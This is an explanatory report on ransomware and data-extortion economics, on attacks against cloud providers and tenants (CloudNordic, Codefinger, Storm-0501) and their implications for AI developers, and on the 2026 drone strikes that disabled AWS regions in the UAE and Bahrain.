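Some gangs have stopped encrypting their victims' files and only steal data. This is faster and simpler, a researcher at Nord Security told Infosecurity Magazine, so one group can attack many companies at once. But it leaves the victim's factories running, which removes the most urgent reason to pay.

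### When paying for a decryption key makes sense

A company whose systems are encrypted can pay for a key or rebuild from backups. The financial side of that choice depends on six quantities:

- L is the loss for each day of outage.
- T0 is the length of the outage in days if the company does not pay.
- T1 is its length if the company pays and the key works.
- p is the probability that the key works.
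- R is the ransom.
- C is the legal and future costs of paying, such as lawyers' fees, penalties where the law restricts payment, and the risk of attracting further demands.

If the company refuses, it loses L × T0. If it pays, it spends R + C and then has an outage of T1 days with probability p, or T0 days if the key fails. The expected cost of paying is therefore:

R + C + L × [p × T1 + (1 − p) × T0]

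Paying is cheaper than refusing only if:

p × L × (T0 − T1) > R + C

The left side is the expected value of the days saved. T1 is never zero, because the company has to remove the intruder, decrypt its machines and test them even with a working key. The formula assumes that a failed key wastes no time. Any delay would make paying less attractive.

In an invented example, a server assembler loses $2 million a day while its systems are down. Recovery would take 20 days from backups or 8 days with a working key, and the company thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of getting one if it pays. The gang wants $10 million, and paying would bring another $4 million in other costs.

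0.7 × $2 million × (20 − 8) = $16.8 million

This exceeds the total cost of $14 million, so on financial grounds the company should pay. But if better backups cut the recovery time from 20 days to 15, the expected saving falls to $9.8 million and the company should refuse. Faster recovery is therefore useful even if it doesn't prevent attacks.

A manager who counts every missed delivery as lost revenue may overstate the daily loss and pay a ransom that the company has no financial reason to pay. If the invented company could later make up three-quarters of its missed shipments, as TSMC did in 2018, it would lose closer to $500,000 a day. With the original 20-day recovery, the expected saving would then be only $4.2 million, far below the cost of paying.

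### A key that cannot work

If p is zero, the left side of the formula is zero however large the daily loss, so paying never makes sense. Coveware's *Nitrogen Ransomware* (2026) described such a case in February, three months before the attack on Foxconn. Coveware, which helps extortion victims respond and negotiate, had examined the Nitrogen program that attacks ESXi, software that runs many virtual servers on one physical machine.

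This type of ransomware uses pairs of mathematically linked keys. The gang puts a public key in the malware and keeps the matching private key to sell to the victim. Because of a programming mistake, Nitrogen's malware overwrites four bytes of the public key in the computer's memory before using it to encrypt files. Nobody has a private key that matches the damaged public key, so even Nitrogen cannot unlock the files, and a victim without backups loses them for good.

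Nobody has publicly established whether this program ran at Foxconn or whether Nitrogen had corrected the mistake by May. Coveware advises victims to examine the malware that encrypted their own files before deciding what to do. The mistake also hurts Nitrogen, because victims who hear about it have a strong reason not to pay.

### Why paying for silence is different

WhiteArmor had encrypted nothing at Foxconn, so it had no key to sell. T0 and T1 were the same, and a payment could not shorten an outage but could only buy a promise not to publish.

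Such a promise has a financial value if it makes publication less likely. Suppose that publication would cost the company H, and that paying lowers its probability from q0 to q1. Paying then makes sense only if:

(q0 − q1) × H > R + C

If paying WhiteArmor's price of $15 million lowered the probability of publication by ten percentage points, it would be worthwhile only if publication would cost Foxconn more than $150 million, leaving out the other costs. Some of the harm is also done before a gang makes its demand, and the company may have to warn the people in the files whether or not it pays.

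A victim can test a decryption key on a few sample files and learn within days whether it works on the rest, but it has no way to confirm that the gang has deleted the stolen data. The gang can show the victim an empty folder and keep a copy elsewhere. Even if the ransomware's developers honour the agreement, an affiliate may keep its own copy.

When police took down the gang LockBit in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that many lawyers and security specialists had recommended paying LockBit because they thought it had a strong financial interest in keeping its word. Few victims who paid had seen their data published, but that showed only that LockBit had not yet used its copies.

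In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have them deleted, but a second criminal group turned out to have samples. MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid a gang called The Gentlemen after an attack the same month. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the gang later began listing MIP's clients on its leak site to extort them as well.

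Some payments buy what the victim wants, as James Finlay of Coveware acknowledged in ASCII.jp's *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026), though he also described a victim who had to pay eight times. Coveware has a commercial interest in the question because its owner, Veeam, sells backup software. In 2025, Coveware said that paying to suppress stolen data had "de minimis to zero utility", according to SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining*. That may be too strong for a victim who only needs a delay, for instance until a court case or merger ends. A delay helps much less with records such as identity numbers, which stay useful to criminals for decades.

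### TSMC data: $70 million in 2023, three bitcoin in 2026

In June 2023, LockBit named TSMC on its leak site and demanded $70 million. TSMC said the breach had occurred at Kinmax, a Taiwanese supplier of IT equipment, and that the data concerned the initial setup and configuration of servers. It stopped exchanging data with Kinmax and said its own operations and customers' information were unaffected. Paying would have bought only a promise from LockBit, which was later found to be keeping other victims' files.

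In November 2026 a seller on a criminal forum offered about 46,000 records of TSMC employees for three bitcoin (just under $200,000). The seller threatened to release everything if nobody bought the data by 15 November, according to TechRadar's *TSMC confirms cyberattack and data breach* (2026). A sample contained addresses, bank account numbers and emergency contacts for 499 employees.

TSMC confirmed that data on current and former employees had appeared online and matched records held by an outside cloud provider, which it did not name. It had found no sign of a breach of its own systems and said the data had nothing to do with its customers. It did not confirm the number of records, according to *Данные 46 000 сотрудников TSMC выставили на продажу за 3 BTC* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. The deadline has passed, but it is unclear whether the seller found a buyer or released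 the rest.

LockBit's price was about 350 times higher, although leaked server settings probably harm individuals less than leaked bank details and identity numbers. One likely reason is that the two prices were set for different payers. LockBit was demanding money from TSMC, one of the world's richest companies, and could ask for whatever it thought TSMC might pay to avoid embarrassment. The seller in 2026 was offering the records to other criminals at about $4 each, and they would pay only what they expected to earn from fraud. Cybernews' *Chip giant TSMC, hot target for identity theft, confirms data breach* instead describes the three bitcoin as a ransom, in which case the seller asked TSMC for remarkably little.

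### How many victims pay

Estimates of the share of victims who pay range from less than a tenth to more than a quarter, largely because they cover different groups of victims.

| Victims counted | Period | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Coveware's cases, all types | July to September 2025 | 23% |
| Coveware's cases, all types | April to June 2026 | 19% |
| Coveware's cases, data theft alone | July to September 2025 | 19% |
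| Coveware's cases, data theft alone | April to June 2026 | 15% |
| Chainalysis estimate | 2025 | 28% |
| Victims whose decision became public | 2025 | just under 8% |

The 2025 figures for Coveware's cases come from TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?*, and Help Net Security reports the estimate by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. The lowest figure comes from a Ransomnews analysis reported in DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026). It probably understates the share of victims who pay, because companies tend to keep quiet about paying but can announce a refusal with pride. Coveware's figures may overstate it, since victims considering payment have more reason to hire a negotiator.

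Coveware's figures give the best evidence of a decline because they have a consistent basis. The share of victims who pay has fallen more steeply in campaigns that steal data from many organisations at once through a flaw in shared software. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) estimates that nearly 20 per cent of 100 to 150 victims paid in one such campaign. In the next, which exploited the file-transfer program MOVEit, about 2.5 per cent of 2,000 to 3,000 victims paid. Coveware recorded no payments in a later campaign with several hundred victims. The MOVEit figures still imply 50 to 75 payments, compared with 20 to 30 in the earlier campaign, so a gang can make up for a lower payment rate by attacking more companies.

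A few large payments can have the same effect. The average payment in Coveware's cases was about $377,000 in the third quarter of 2025 and $1.88 million in the second quarter of 2026. Multiplying by the share of victims who paid gives the gangs' average income per attack:

2025: 0.23 × $377,000 = about $87,000

2026: 0.19 × $1,880,000 = about $357,000

The average income per attack quadrupled even though fewer victims paid. The 2026 average was high largely because a handful of law firms paid a group called Silent Ransom to keep clients' legal records private, and the median payment was only $150,000. A quarter later, according to Help Net Security, the average had dropped to just over $1 million and the median had risen to $400,000. Gangs can therefore profit even if many victims refuse to pay, as long as they occasionally find one that will pay heavily to protect its secrets. A manufacturer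 that holds other companies' chip and server designs is an obvious candidate.

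## CloudNordic and Codefinger: ransomware against cloud providers and their customers

A cloud provider keeps data for many companies, so criminals can attack either the provider or a single customer's account. In August 2023 an attack on the Danish hosting company CloudNordic destroyed most of its customers' data, including the backups. In late 2024 a group known as Codefinger locked files belonging to two of Amazon's cloud customers without breaking into Amazon's systems.

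### How CloudNordic lost its servers and backups together

CloudNordic and its sister company AzeroCloud hosted websites, email and servers for Danish businesses. Attackers shut down all these systems at four in the morning on Friday 18 August 2023. CloudNordic described the attack in a public notice, which LowEndBox's *Danish Cloud Hosting Provider, CloudNordic, Loses All Client Data After Ransomware Attack* (2023) reprints in English.

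CloudNordic had been moving servers from one data centre to another. It thought some of the machines probably already carried malware that its firewalls and antivirus software had missed and the attackers had not yet used. During the move, staff wired servers from previously separate networks to the internal network that CloudNordic used to manage all its machines. This gave the attackers a route to the central administration systems. TSMC's staff had made a similar mistake in 2018 when they connected an infected tool to a trusted network.

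CloudNordic had two backup systems, but the attackers could reach both from the management network. They encrypted the disks of every server and both sets of backups. A second backup can protect against a disk failure or a fire, but it adds little protection against an intruder with administrator access to both backups.

The attackers encrypted whole disks from the administration systems, so they did not need to log in to customers' machines. CloudNordic saw no sign that anyone had copied large amounts of data, which suggests ordinary ransomware rather than double extortion.

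### The unpaid ransom and the customers' losses

According to Tech Monitor, the attackers demanded six bitcoin, then worth about $157,000, and the police advised against paying. CloudNordic wrote that it "cannot and do not want to" meet the demand, but did not explain why it could not. Data Center Dynamics cited Danish press reports that the attack had hit hundreds of companies. Even if only 200 were hit, the ransom came to less than $800 per company.

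With no usable backups, the outage would never end unless CloudNordic paid, so T0 in the formula for ransom decisions was unlimited. Even a modest chance of getting a working key could have justified the ransom financially. CloudNordic's refusal probably had more to do with principle, police advice or distrust of the attackers than with the size of the ransom.

Most customers lost everything they had stored with the company. CloudNordic set up new web servers, mail servers and name servers (which tell browsers where to find a website), but they were empty. "There is no company left," the director of one customer, 5610eu, told Danish radio. CloudNordic's own director did not expect any customers to stay.

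Some customers could recover part of their data from copies outside CloudNordic's control. The company suggested local backups and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves public web pages. Old emails might also remain on a customer's own computer, but CloudNordic warned that changing the existing account's settings would make the mail program delete them. To keep them, customers had to create a new account and move the messages to it.

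Ransomware struck the American cloud provider DataResolution.net on Christmas Eve 2018. The company chose to restore its systems from backups instead of paying, according to a source at one of its customers cited in KrebsOnSecurity's *Cloud Hosting Provider DataResolution.net Battling Christmas Eve Ransomware Attack* (2019). Its customers still lost access to their systems over the holiday.

### Codefinger: encryption with a key Amazon did not have

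The security company Halcyon named the group Codefinger and described its method in *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025). The group attacked customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), who stored files in its S3 service, which keeps them in containers called buckets. Both known victims were software developers whose systems ran on AWS, according to Halcyon's *Ransomware Operators Continue to Hone Techniques to Encrypt Data on the Cloud*.

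Codefinger looked for leaked or public access keys, the credentials that programs use to log in to AWS. It used the ones that could read and write a customer's files to have S3 encrypt those files, through a feature that lets customers supply their own encryption key. The feature is meant for customers who don't want AWS to hold their encryption keys, so AWS discards the key after carrying out the request. Because the attackers had chosen the key, they kept the only copy.

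The attackers did not exploit a vulnerability in AWS, as the company confirmed in *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects*. Their requests carried genuine credentials and used a documented feature that had existed since 2014.

AWS could not undo the encryption either. Its logs kept only a kind of fingerprint computed from the key, and nobody can recover the key from it. Guessing the key is impractical because a 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible values. A computer testing a trillion trillion keys a second would need more than 10⁴⁵ years to try them all.

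Codefinger also scheduled the files for deletion within seven days and left a ransom note threatening to end negotiations if the victim changed the account's permissions. The victim therefore risked ending negotiations by canceling the stolen access key, which is the obvious response to such a theft.

Halcyon called the loss permanent without the attackers' key. That is true of the encrypted files, but S3 can be set to keep earlier versions of overwritten files. A victim that had turned this on could have restored those versions, unless the stolen key also allowed the attackers to delete them. Recorded Future's *2025 Cloud Threat Hunting and Defense Landscape* (2026) reports that Codefinger looked for buckets without this protection.

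AWS has since made the attack harder. It says that in April 2026 it switched the feature off by default in new buckets, except in its Bahrain and United Arab Emirates regions. It also switched the feature off in existing buckets, but only in accounts that had no files encrypted with it. The feature had stayed on by default for more than 11 years after a more convenient alternative appeared in November 2014, which AWS says left it with no practical security benefit.

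### Attacks on tenants through the control plane

Codefinger's victims were tenants, customers with separate accounts on a provider's shared infrastructure. An attacker who steals the right credentials can use the control plane, the provider's management software, to encrypt or delete a tenant's data without installing malware. Attackers used valid accounts in every 2025 case Recorded Future studied in which they got past the edge of a cloud environment.

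Bling Libra, another group that attacked S3 customers, copied the contents of buckets to its own systems, deleted the originals and demanded a ransom. Deletion is simpler than encryption because the attackers do not have to manage keys, and it is as damaging if the victim has no other copy.

A group called Storm-0501 did more damage in Microsoft's cloud. It first broke into the office network of a large company with several subsidiaries. There it found an automated account with full administrator rights in the cloud but no second login check, and reset the account's password. It gave itself ownership of all the company's cloud subscriptions, copied data out, and deleted storage and backups, removing protective locks where necessary. It encrypted some of the remaining data with a key it controlled and deleted the key. It then demanded a ransom over Microsoft Teams, using the company's own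 accounts.

An attack on one cloud customer normally leaves the provider's other customers untouched, so a criminal who wants a hundred victims needs credentials for a hundred accounts. An attack on the provider can hit all of its customers at once. Being careful did not protect CloudNordic's customers unless they kept copies of their data elsewhere.

### Who is responsible for what

Large cloud companies split security work with their customers under what they call the shared responsibility model. The provider protects its buildings, its hardware and the software that runs the cloud. The customer protects its credentials, decides who can use which files, and chooses settings such as whether to keep earlier versions of those files. AWS referred to this model in its statement to Halcyon, and said it warns customers when it learns of exposed keys and may restrict what those keys can do. It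 also recommended credentials that expire quickly, which give a thief less time to use them.

Under this division, CloudNordic was responsible for its own failure, and AWS customers were responsible for the keys leaked in the Codefinger attacks. But customers can lose their data in either case, and a provider's default settings affect how much harm a customer's mistake can do. AWS had left on a feature that most customers didn't need, which allowed Codefinger to use it.

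Vercel, a platform for running websites and applications, had a similar problem with defaults. After attackers broke into it in 2026, Trend Micro found that anyone with internal access could read customers' stored credentials unless the customers had marked them as sensitive. Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* argues that such platforms break the shared responsibility model by leaving customers to turn on basic protection themselves. The criticism also applies to AWS's old setting, though AWS's customers could have avoided the attack by keeping their keys secret.

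### Which backups survive

A backup is useful only if the attacker cannot alter it with the access they already have. The table compares three kinds of attack, assuming an intruder at the provider has the same access as the CloudNordic intruder had.

| Location of the copy | Provider's management network (CloudNordic) | Customer's storage key (Codefinger) | Customer's administrator account (Storm-0501) |
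|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier versions in the same storage | Lost | Survive if the key cannot delete them | Probably lost |
| Time-locked copy in the same account | Lost | Survives | Survives if administrators cannot remove the lock |
| Separate account with the same provider | Lost | Survives | Survives if the intruder cannot log in to it |
| Another provider or offline storage, with separate logins | Survives | Survives | Survives |

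Recorded Future recommends most of these measures, including a lock that production accounts cannot override and regular copies outside AWS's control. An automatically updated copy also needs to keep earlier versions, because otherwise it may replace good files with encrypted ones.

### What an AI developer could lose

A company that trains AI models in the cloud stores its datasets, code and checkpoints there. A company that runs finished models to answer users' requests (inference) stores the models' weights, the numerical values produced by training. Both also store keys for other services.

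Some datasets are easier to replace than others. A developer can download public web pages again, although some will have changed or disappeared, and clean them again if it still has the code. It would have to pay people again to write or label examples. Records of users' past conversations may be impossible to recreate.

Access keys are easy to replace, and the main danger is that a thief will use them before that happens. But a company that loses an encryption key also loses any data that only that key can unlock. Finished weights are expensive to recreate because the developer has to repeat the training. However, a model in use also has copies on inference servers, which an attack on storage alone may not reach.

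Checkpoints can be the most urgent loss. In a hypothetical example, a developer rents 10,000 GPUs at $3 an hour each, or $720,000 a day, for a 60-day training run. On day 45, an attacker encrypts every checkpoint. If the machines are still running, the developer can save their current state to a separate account and lose very little. If the attacker also shuts the machines down, the developer loses 45 days of computing, worth $32.4 million.

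Weekly copies in an account the attacker cannot reach would limit the loss to seven days, or about $5 million, and daily copies would limit it to $720,000. They would also greatly reduce the ransom worth paying.

Backups cannot undo the theft of data. In November 2026, an attacker broke into a server at NEAR AI, an inference provider, through a flaw in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. For a day the attacker could have watched users' requests as the server processed them, according to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026). These included requests in a confidential mode, which was supposed to hide data even from the server's operator but could not protect it from a flaw in the software that processed it. The attacker also downloaded account details of about 100 users, and logs exposed two customers' access keys.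 NEAR AI paused its cloud service while it investigated.

### Brev and the theft of AI access

In the autumn of 2026 Nvidia told some users of Brev, its cloud platform for AI developers, that a security incident might have exposed their SSH keys. Developers use these keys to log in to remote machines and run commands. The unauthorised activity lasted from 4 to 20 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*.

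Nvidia replaced the keys on customers' machines and said it had found no evidence that anyone had misused them. It has not explained how the intruders got in or whether they reached customers' data or running jobs. Replacing the keys stops intruders from using the old ones again, but it does not remove anything they may have installed during those 16 days.

The Brev incident combines the two kinds of attack, because an intrusion at the provider may have exposed credentials for many tenants' machines. The same month, October, the security company Wiz counted at least nine AI developer platforms with security incidents and found that attackers were searching for stored credentials that gave access to AI models. With two stolen keys for Amazon's AI service, they made about 2.5 million requests worth $100,000 at list prices. A thief can use or resell such access without asking the victim for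 a ransom.

In November and December, two ransomware groups also claimed to have stolen Nvidia's engineering documents. Nvidia said it had found no sign of a break-in, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly hit by another data breach* (2026). Nothing published connects these claims to Brev.

### Has ransomware stopped a major cloud region or training cluster?

None of these cases shows ransomware halting a major cloud region or a frontier training cluster. CloudNordic was a small host, and the ransomware attacks on AWS and Microsoft's cloud that Recorded Future describes all hit individual tenants. An attack on one tenant could still stop a training run if that tenant were the developer running it.

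Smaller AI cloud companies may be easier targets than Amazon or Microsoft. In October 2026 the security company Lava reported that about 300 organisations had left an Nvidia monitoring tool open to the internet on more than 2,000 GPU servers. Hundreds of these servers were at risk from a flaw that let outsiders crash the tool without a password and possibly slow AI work on the same machine, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*. Nvidia released a fix, and Lava did not report any attacks using the flaw.

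## Amazon's Gulf data centres in 2026: drone strikes on a cloud provider

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates and disabled most of a major cloud region, which no known ransomware attack has done. Another drone landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. Six months later AWS told customers that it could not recover some of their data.

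### How two cloud regions went offline

The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran the day before, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. AWS has one cloud region in the UAE and another in Bahrain, each with three availability zones. The strikes knocked out two of the UAE zones, and a power failure took down one in Bahrain, according to *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* in Tom's Hardware. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that run data centres on the largest scale.

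The third UAE zone kept running in March, with faults in some services, but by September AWS listed it among the zones it was trying to restore. Drones disrupted the Bahrain region again on 24 March, and the Financial Times reported a fire at an AWS-linked site there on 1 April, according to Centrum.cz. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a second Bahrain zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. By the end of April, AWS had stopped billing customers in both regions and had warned that repairs would take several more months.

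AWS gave its assessment of the damage on 15 September:

| Where a customer kept its only copy | AWS's position |
|---|---|
| UAE, in the zone called mec1-az2 | Cannot restore access |
| UAE, in either of the other zones | Still working on recovery |
| Bahrain, in one zone or several | Cannot restore access |

AWS has not said how much data it lost or how many customers were affected, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. AWS promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027. In late October, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) still cited the September announcement as the latest position.

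### From structural damage to failed payments

The explosions damaged the buildings and cut the power supply. Fires broke out at some sites, and the water used to fight them damaged more equipment.

According to Centrum.cz, an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider describes "significant structural damage" to one UAE building from a direct hit. Fourteen server racks there were out of action and the strike had affected five more. Water had entered the building and the cooling had failed. A second building had a small fire after an indirect hit, although AWS said publicly that drones had directly struck both. Centrum.cz puts the buildings in Dubai, but the Wall Street Journal puts the damaged UAE facility in Abu Dhabi.

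The six-month outage was probably due more to damage to the building than to the 19 damaged racks, since a large data centre can hold thousands. Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat and have to shut down soon after the cooling stops, even if they are undamaged. Before restarting them, engineers had to make the structure safe, dry it out, and repair the power and cooling. They did this during a war that had closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route into the Gulf, which made heavy electrical equipment slower and more expensive to deliver.

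The failure also spread through software. Business Standard reported that AWS prioritised its S3 storage service and DynamoDB database because many other services depend on them. AWS also wrote software fixes that could work before the sites were repaired, but some services needed the physical equipment.

The outage affected people who had never dealt with Amazon. Three large banks, Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, reported disruption. The payments companies Hubpay and Alaan, the ride and delivery service Careem, and the data company Snowflake also reported disruption.

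Even so, the harm stayed mostly local. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) contrasts this with earlier AWS software faults that caused outages around the world. A software fault can spread to every region that runs the same code, but engineers can usually reverse it, while a drone can do permanent damage but affects only what is near the impact.

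### What availability zones protect against

Cloud providers expect individual data centres to fail. Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame told AP that when one does, others in the same zone take over, usually without customers noticing. If several fail at once, the rest may not have enough capacity for all the work.

The same is true of whole zones. Suppose a region has three equal zones, each running at two-thirds of its capacity. If one fails, the other two can carry all the work at full capacity, but if two fail, the remaining zone can carry only half.

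The protection therefore depends on how often two zones are down together. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a 1 per cent chance of being down at any moment, independently of the others. The chance that two or more are down is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03 per cent

The first term covers the three ways that exactly two zones can fail, and the second covers the loss of all three. On these figures, a customer using all three zones would lose at least two of them about one-thirtieth as often as a customer using a single zone would have an outage.

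The calculation multiplies the zones' failure probabilities, which is valid only if one zone's failure doesn't make another's more likely. That is a fair assumption for a broken generator or an ordinary fire, but not for a coordinated attack, because one decision sends drones to several zones.

To see the effect, keep each zone's risk at about 1 per cent, but suppose that only half of it comes from the zone's own accidents. The other half is the risk of an attack that disables all three zones at once. The chance that two or more are down becomes:

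0.005 + 0.995 × (3 × 0.005² × 0.995 + 0.005³) = 0.0051, or about 0.5 per cent

A double failure is 17 times more likely even though each zone is as reliable as before, so records of how often individual zones fail would not show the increase. Peacetime records would also leave out the attack.

Slow repairs make it more likely that several zones will be down at once. Bahrain's zones failed weeks apart, but the region still went down because the first was apparently not back when the second failed. A zone that fails once every ten years is out of service about 0.03 per cent of the time if the repair takes a day, and about 5 per cent if it takes six months. An attacker can also see which zones are still down and target the others.

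Placing zones farther apart would help, but it would slow the service. AP reports that the zones in an AWS region are all within 100 kilometres of one another. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so waiting for a second zone to confirm each change delays a database by only about one millisecond. A round trip to a copy 5,000 kilometres away in Europe takes at least 50 milliseconds. Customers therefore usually let distant copies lag behind and accept that they may lose the latest changes.

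Placing data centres a hundred kilometres apart is enough to stop a fire or a local power cut from affecting more than one. But the Shahed drones that Iran was firing at the Gulf can fly hundreds of miles, according to Financial Express' *Why billion-dollar defenses have trouble stopping $35,000 drones*. The fences, guards and cameras at data centres are meant to stop intruders and do nothing against an attack from the air.

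AWS acknowledged in September that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ [availability zone] services are designed to withstand". Customers who had spread their data across several Bahrain zones were protected against ordinary failures, but they still lost the data if they had no copy elsewhere. The same drones could reach every zone, just as one intruder had been able to reach both of the backup systems that CloudNordic lost in 2023.

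### Did Iran choose the data centres?

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of its armed forces, said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosted American military work there. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) quotes another version of the claim, that the site had "played a key role in providing intelligence to the US military".

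AWS declined to comment on the claim. Sean Gorman, a contractor for the US Air Force, told DefenseScoop that the military keeps its more sensitive cloud data in facilities inside the United States. He said the strikes might have affected data belonging to contractors, or data not used in operations. The site may therefore have done some military work, but less important work than the Guards claimed.

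It was unclear at first whether anyone had aimed at the data centres. AWS said that unidentified objects had hit one of its UAE sites, and Bloomberg reported that a connection with the war was unclear. According to The Stack, AWS did not name drones as the cause until nearly 36 hours after it first reported disruption.

Iran could plausibly have hit the data centres by accident, because it was firing at so many places. Rabechault (2026) reported in *Gulf defences unprepared for Iranian drones, analysts say* that the UAE had counted more than 800 drones and nearly 200 missiles by 3 March. They hit a luxury hotel and a French base, among other places. Some drones may also have missed their targets because air defences had damaged or jammed them.

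A Shahed flies to coordinates that its operators enter before launch. A stray drone could explain one damaged data centre, but strays are a less likely explanation for two damaged in separate zones on the same day, plus a near miss at a third site in another country. This is strong circumstantial evidence that Iran chose Amazon's sites, though nobody has independently verified which type of drone hit each of them.

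Later Iranian statements are weaker evidence of intent than they might seem, because Iran had an obvious reason to present even a lucky hit as planned. In late March the Guards published a list of 18 companies they might attack, including American technology firms and the Emirati AI company G42. ABNA's *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu*, which relays the Iranian news agency Tasnim, presents the UAE sites as deliberate targets too. Mehr, another Iranian news agency, also calls the attacks deliberate and argues that data centres serving both the economy and the military lose their protection as civilian sites. The case for intent is therefore somewhat stronger for Bahrain, where the Guards gave a specific reason soon after the strike, than for the UAE.

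Whatever Iran intended in March, it has since used the threat of more strikes for coercion. In October the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, told governments, funds and firms in the region to deny "finance, equity, land, and energy" to AI companies that help Iran's enemies, or face "enforcement". His demand was about an ordinary war, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want such threats to prevent a dangerous race in AI.

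### Who got their data back

In March AWS urged customers to restore their systems from remote backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe", according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully back. Other customers probably found the move harder, because the outage also affected the web console and command-line tools they use to manage their AWS systems.

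AWS said in September that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy from the damaged regions, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). In Bahrain, some customers had several weeks to copy their data out between the first strikes and the failure of the second zone. Those who waited for AWS to repair the region lost whatever they had not copied.

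ABNA gives much bleaker figures, which it attributes to the Wall Street Journal. It says AWS had restored only five of more than 130 services in the UAE, and five of more than 140 in Bahrain. These figures count types of service, such as a database or a message queue, not customers still without a working system. The two accounts could both be true if most customers recovered by moving their systems elsewhere.

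### When the law keeps data in the country

Some organisations may not have been free to move their data abroad. The Gulf states require companies and public bodies to keep sensitive data within national borders, according to Tiền Phong's *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran*, a Vietnamese article based on a report by Responsible Statecraft. These data-residency rules give a government legal control over the data, but in a war they can also prevent the owner from moving it to safety.

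The problem is worst in a small country like Bahrain, whose main island is only about 50 kilometres long, so no second site there can be far from the first. AWS has no other region in Bahrain, so a customer that had to keep its data in the country would have needed a copy with a different provider or in its own building, and that copy would still have been within range of the same drones.

AWS has not said who lost data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the lost data was subject to such rules. Some customers may instead have decided that a copy abroad was not worth the cost.

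Frederic Schneider of the Middle East Council on Global Affairs suggests that Gulf states keep copies of critical data outside the region while retaining legal control over them. Estonia has done something similar since 2019, keeping copies of its core government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval.

Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla, told EnterpriseAM that the UAE had been prominent in discussions of such "digital embassies", but no Gulf state has one yet. A host country has to accept equipment on its territory that it can't inspect. The country that owns the data also has to trust the host, because whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what its computers are doing.

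Encryption solves part of this problem. If a state sent an encrypted backup abroad and kept the key at home, the host could not read the data. But the state would also need a copy of the key that could survive an attack at home. Running a tax office or a payment system from the backup would also require decrypting the data on foreign soil, unless the computers there used special hardware that keeps data hidden during processing.

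### The effect on planned AI data centres

The strikes came while the Gulf states were trying to attract the world's largest AI companies. According to the property company JLL, the Middle East has about 1 gigawatt of data centre capacity, with 2.2 gigawatts under construction and another 12 gigawatts planned. Nobody has reported that the strikes interrupted the training of an advanced AI model, so their main effect on AI so far has been on companies' construction plans.

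The largest project is a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, led by G42. In September the UAE was revising the plans because of the war, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, 2026). The new proposal, which is not final, would spread data centres across the country instead of putting them all on one 26-square-kilometre site.

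If the campus were split into ten equal sites, a drone that disabled one would remove a tenth of the capacity. But AWS's sites in the UAE were also separate, and two of its zones failed on the same day. Splitting up the campus would also make it harder to use all the chips for a single training run, because they have to exchange data constantly, which is slower over longer distances.

The revision is not expected to affect the first phase, Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt project of about $30 billion. OpenAI announced it in *Introducing Stargate UAE* and expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026. G42's data centre company, Khazna, said this autumn that it would deliver that capacity by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) also projects 200 megawatts for December, but the research group's latest satellite image of the site dates from November 2025, before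 the war, so the projection can't confirm that work has stayed on schedule.

OpenAI's commitment is less certain. Emirati and American officials had announced that OpenAI would be the campus's first tenant and eventually take a fifth of the capacity. By mid-September it had still not signed a lease, and the deal "appears to be stalled", according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by MSN as *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). OpenAI did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

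ABNA greatly exaggerated this by claiming that the entire 5-gigawatt project had been suspended. A stalled lease doesn't stop construction, and Khazna was still promising to deliver the first part on time. The war is an obvious reason for OpenAI to hesitate, but the two sides could also disagree about price or other terms. If OpenAI never signs, G42 and its partners will need another customer for a site built with OpenAI in mind.

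EnterpriseAM found in October that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects elsewhere in the Gulf had continued without widespread stoppages. Some projects are late because data centre builders around the world are competing for the same equipment, and others are late because the strait is closed. G42 and the Saudi AI company Humain plan to harden their sites against attack.

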